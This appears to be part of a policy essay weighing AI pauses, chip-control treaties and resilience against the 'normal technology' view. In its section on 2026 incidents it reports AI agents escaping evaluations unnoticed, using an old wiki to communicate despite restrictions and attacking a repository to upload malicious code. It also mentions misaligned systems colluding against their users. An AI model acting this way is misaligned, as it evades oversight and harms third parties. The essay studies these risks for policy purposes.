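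Supporters of a treaty reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck, the chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China to control AI. Chip factories, their large customers and data centres would have to register and be inspected, much as makers and sellers of addictive medicines already are. Those rules annoy doctors and pharmacists, but a month's supply of the sedative Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody calls the result a police state. It would be hard to evade the controls with ordinary devices because, by Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers working together.

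That share would fall as algorithms improved. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, matching today's best model would take only 0.2 to 0.4% of today's devices after three years. Coordinating that many devices would still be very difficult, but the bottleneck would be much weaker. To preserve it, a treaty would also have to slow research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft is meant to do. A comparison with medicine factories does not cover rules about what scientists may publish.

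Narayanan and Kapoor's point about open models is strongest for models already in circulation, while the chip argument concerns models that nobody has trained yet. A halt that also covered developers behind the frontier could stop the next open model from catching up, because those developers need chips too. Most open models come from Chinese companies, so a purely American halt would be as brittle as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but an effective agreement with China would be less brittle. In 2025 they judged that the necessary cooperation would have to be unprecedented, and no government has yet agreed to it.

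Astral Codex Ten answers their question about where to stop. Plan A would forbid the training of new open-weight models after 2030. The blog accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom, but doubts that companies would give away models that cost billions of dollars to train. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". The evidence does not support so strong a charge against controls on chips. The charge would be fairer against a ban on small training runs, because inspectors could enforce one only by watching far more people.

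### What resilience would do instead

Resilience means society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm from any source. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training to stop phishing, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or theft. To prevent hacking, they want AI-assisted security tests for hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. They also want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for biological threats, and trusted experts to find gaps in the defenses by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

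The 2026 essay points out that for years programs have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anybody could download these programs, and defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best and could run the programs first. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a less reassuring example from the early internet, when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and concede that government help might have reduced the damage.

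Resilience and restrictions can work together. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people want to use a new model for a serious attack, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year with access to it. Withholding the model limits access to 10 of them until an open model matches it six months later. Better defences take a year to build and then stop 90% of attacks.

| Policy | Expected successful attacks over five years |
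|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Withhold the model | 0.45 |
| Build defences | 0.14 |
| Do both | 0.09 |
| Do both, but withholding delays the defences by six months | 0.14 |
| Do both, and keep open models from catching up for a year | 0.04 |

On these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defences matter far more than withholding the model, which achieves little by itself. But withholding it while people build the defences prevents about a third of the remaining attacks, provided that defenders can still use it. Anthropic tried to arrange this when it gave Mythos only to partners who looked for security flaws. If defenders lose access too, the gain can disappear.

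The comparison also assumes that somebody will build the defences. A government can halt a model with one letter to one company, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and competent work by thousands of hospitals, utilities and agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at building resilience and has done little so far. They would rather repair normal policymaking than work around it. That is a sensible aim over a decade, but it helps less if open models can match the most dangerous ones within months.

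### The halts they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of some halts, such as circuit breakers in stock markets and the power to revoke a self-driving car company's licence. The 2026 essay calls export controls on chips modest, and ranks voluntary pre-release tests low on the scale of extraordinary measures because they can give defenders time to prepare.

Narayanan went further in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked what he would do if a randomised trial showed that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials, but he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and open models lagged far enough behind for a pause to keep the ability from attackers. He also said that if rising capabilities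 favoured attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, people might have to consider where to slow AI down.

These conditions do not require AI to have its own aims, so even the best-known opponents of the successor framing could support a pause on hazard grounds. They would first want a demonstrated danger and a reason to think the pause would affect the people who pose it. The doctors' hypothetical petition, which cited tests of whether AI could help with a virus, could meet their demand for evidence, but the threat would also have to depend on models that attackers could not already download.

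By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating speed as a legitimate concern, writing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still criticise campaigners who rely mainly on slowing capabilities, because they think those campaigners share the industry's belief that technology alone determines what happens to society. Leicht's definition of pacing in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) fits this position. He considers a pause fraught because developers may resume in a worse position, but he would slow AI down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions, which is a reason to limit speed even if every model follows its instructions.

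### Unknown risks and irreversible ones

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI and agrees with much of what it says about the economy, but he disagrees about danger. According to the Knight reply's summary, he argues that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields because its new abilities, unlike those of earlier technologies, emerge in training and surprise even the developers. He concludes that government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

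This is a serious problem for a strategy that hardens specific targets. A government can screen DNA orders because it knows DNA is a route to a weapon, but it cannot screen for a route that nobody has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that hospitals with spare capacity and networks with good backups help against many surprises, including ones unrelated to AI. Thompson's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. Surprising abilities are a good reason to test every model before release and hold back those that fail, but they don't by themselves justify stopping all new training.

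In the 2025 conversation, Cotra raised two further problems with Narayanan's view. He expects defenders to use AI against AI, but misaligned systems might cooperate with one another against the people relying on them. He also expects warning signs, but companies might use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders saw little until late. Narayanan replied that without some measurable warning sign, the argument for intervention resembles a demand to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow. But he agreed that his views would change substantially if AI systems were rapidly gaining broad authority inside AI companies, and he supported rules to make that visible.

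Resilience includes recovery, but recovery is sometimes impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control of an AI would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he calls for immediate investment in restricting what an AI could attack. Resilience can therefore still help, but only through measures completed beforehand. Mirror bacteria would be harder still to prepare for, since nobody could strengthen the immune systems of wild plants and animals in advance. If a superintelligence could defeat any defence people prepared, a halt would be the only protection left. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that conclusion by denying that such a system is likely, so their case against a permanent ban, like the case for one, depends on a prediction.

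It therefore matters how confident Narayanan and Kapoor are entitled to be. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shares many of their doubts about imminent superintelligence but finds no conclusive argument against it, and thinks this should count heavily in collective decisions. He notes that in 2022 a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown software flaws and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific predictions of human parity were about political forecasting and persuasion, which a mathematical proof does not test. But their broader claim, that AI would far surpass people at only a few things, looks weaker than it did.

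"AI as Normal Technology" deals with this uncertainty by favouring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out wrong. A waiting period comes close to meeting that standard, because it delays research very little unless AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. A permanent ban does the most harm if AI is normal, because society would give up benefits for decades to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

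### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The July break-in happened during an evaluation, before any customer could use the model in that form, so it is a direct counterexample to the claim that risks arise at deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026). They say they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

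The concession about precautions matters for policy. In 2025, proponents of the normal-technology view had argued that poorly controlled AI is bad for business, so market pressure would lead companies to take many of the necessary precautions. They had also argued that a system without common sense would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did fail at that early stage, but the failure damaged another company. Agents under evaluation also used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

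Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their general view. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that it was therefore primarily a security failure. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, which is the kind of gradual warning Narayanan had predicted. The public reaction was fierce, and OpenAI paused some training.

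The evidence for gradual warning is weaker than it looks, because people learn only about the escapes that somebody detects. None of the companies affected by the three escapes from Anthropic's tests had noticed them. These agents were not necessarily hiding, but the episode shows that an escape can go unnoticed even without much effort to conceal it. A better test of the prediction would be for outside evaluators to search systematically for escapes and see whether detection keeps up as models improve.

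Since the incidents, the two have moved closer to people who want to slow AI down. They want companies to be liable for their agents, more investment in controlling those agents, and standards for how AI companies are run, which they describe as a key way to control the pace of frontier development. Unlike many safety researchers, they would put extra money into control before alignment. They still oppose treating rogue agents as one unlimited danger, and would defend against specific risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

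The two sides are most likely to agree on recursive self-improvement. In July, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In a September note, he called a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He thinks people keep control as long as the process needs them at enough points, and that a closed loop could remove those points. His concern resembles the one behind Casar's proposal for a "skinny bill" and Amodei's for a waiting period, but he does not expect such a loop to produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks are outside the laboratory.

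He also doubts that the loop is near. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their tests, and Narayanan points out that Anthropic's own chart of its research still showed no work at the highest level of automation. A rule against a fully closed loop would therefore bind no company today. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could keep one engineer to approve changes without understanding them. Regulators would have to check whether people can still follow the work as well as whether they are present.
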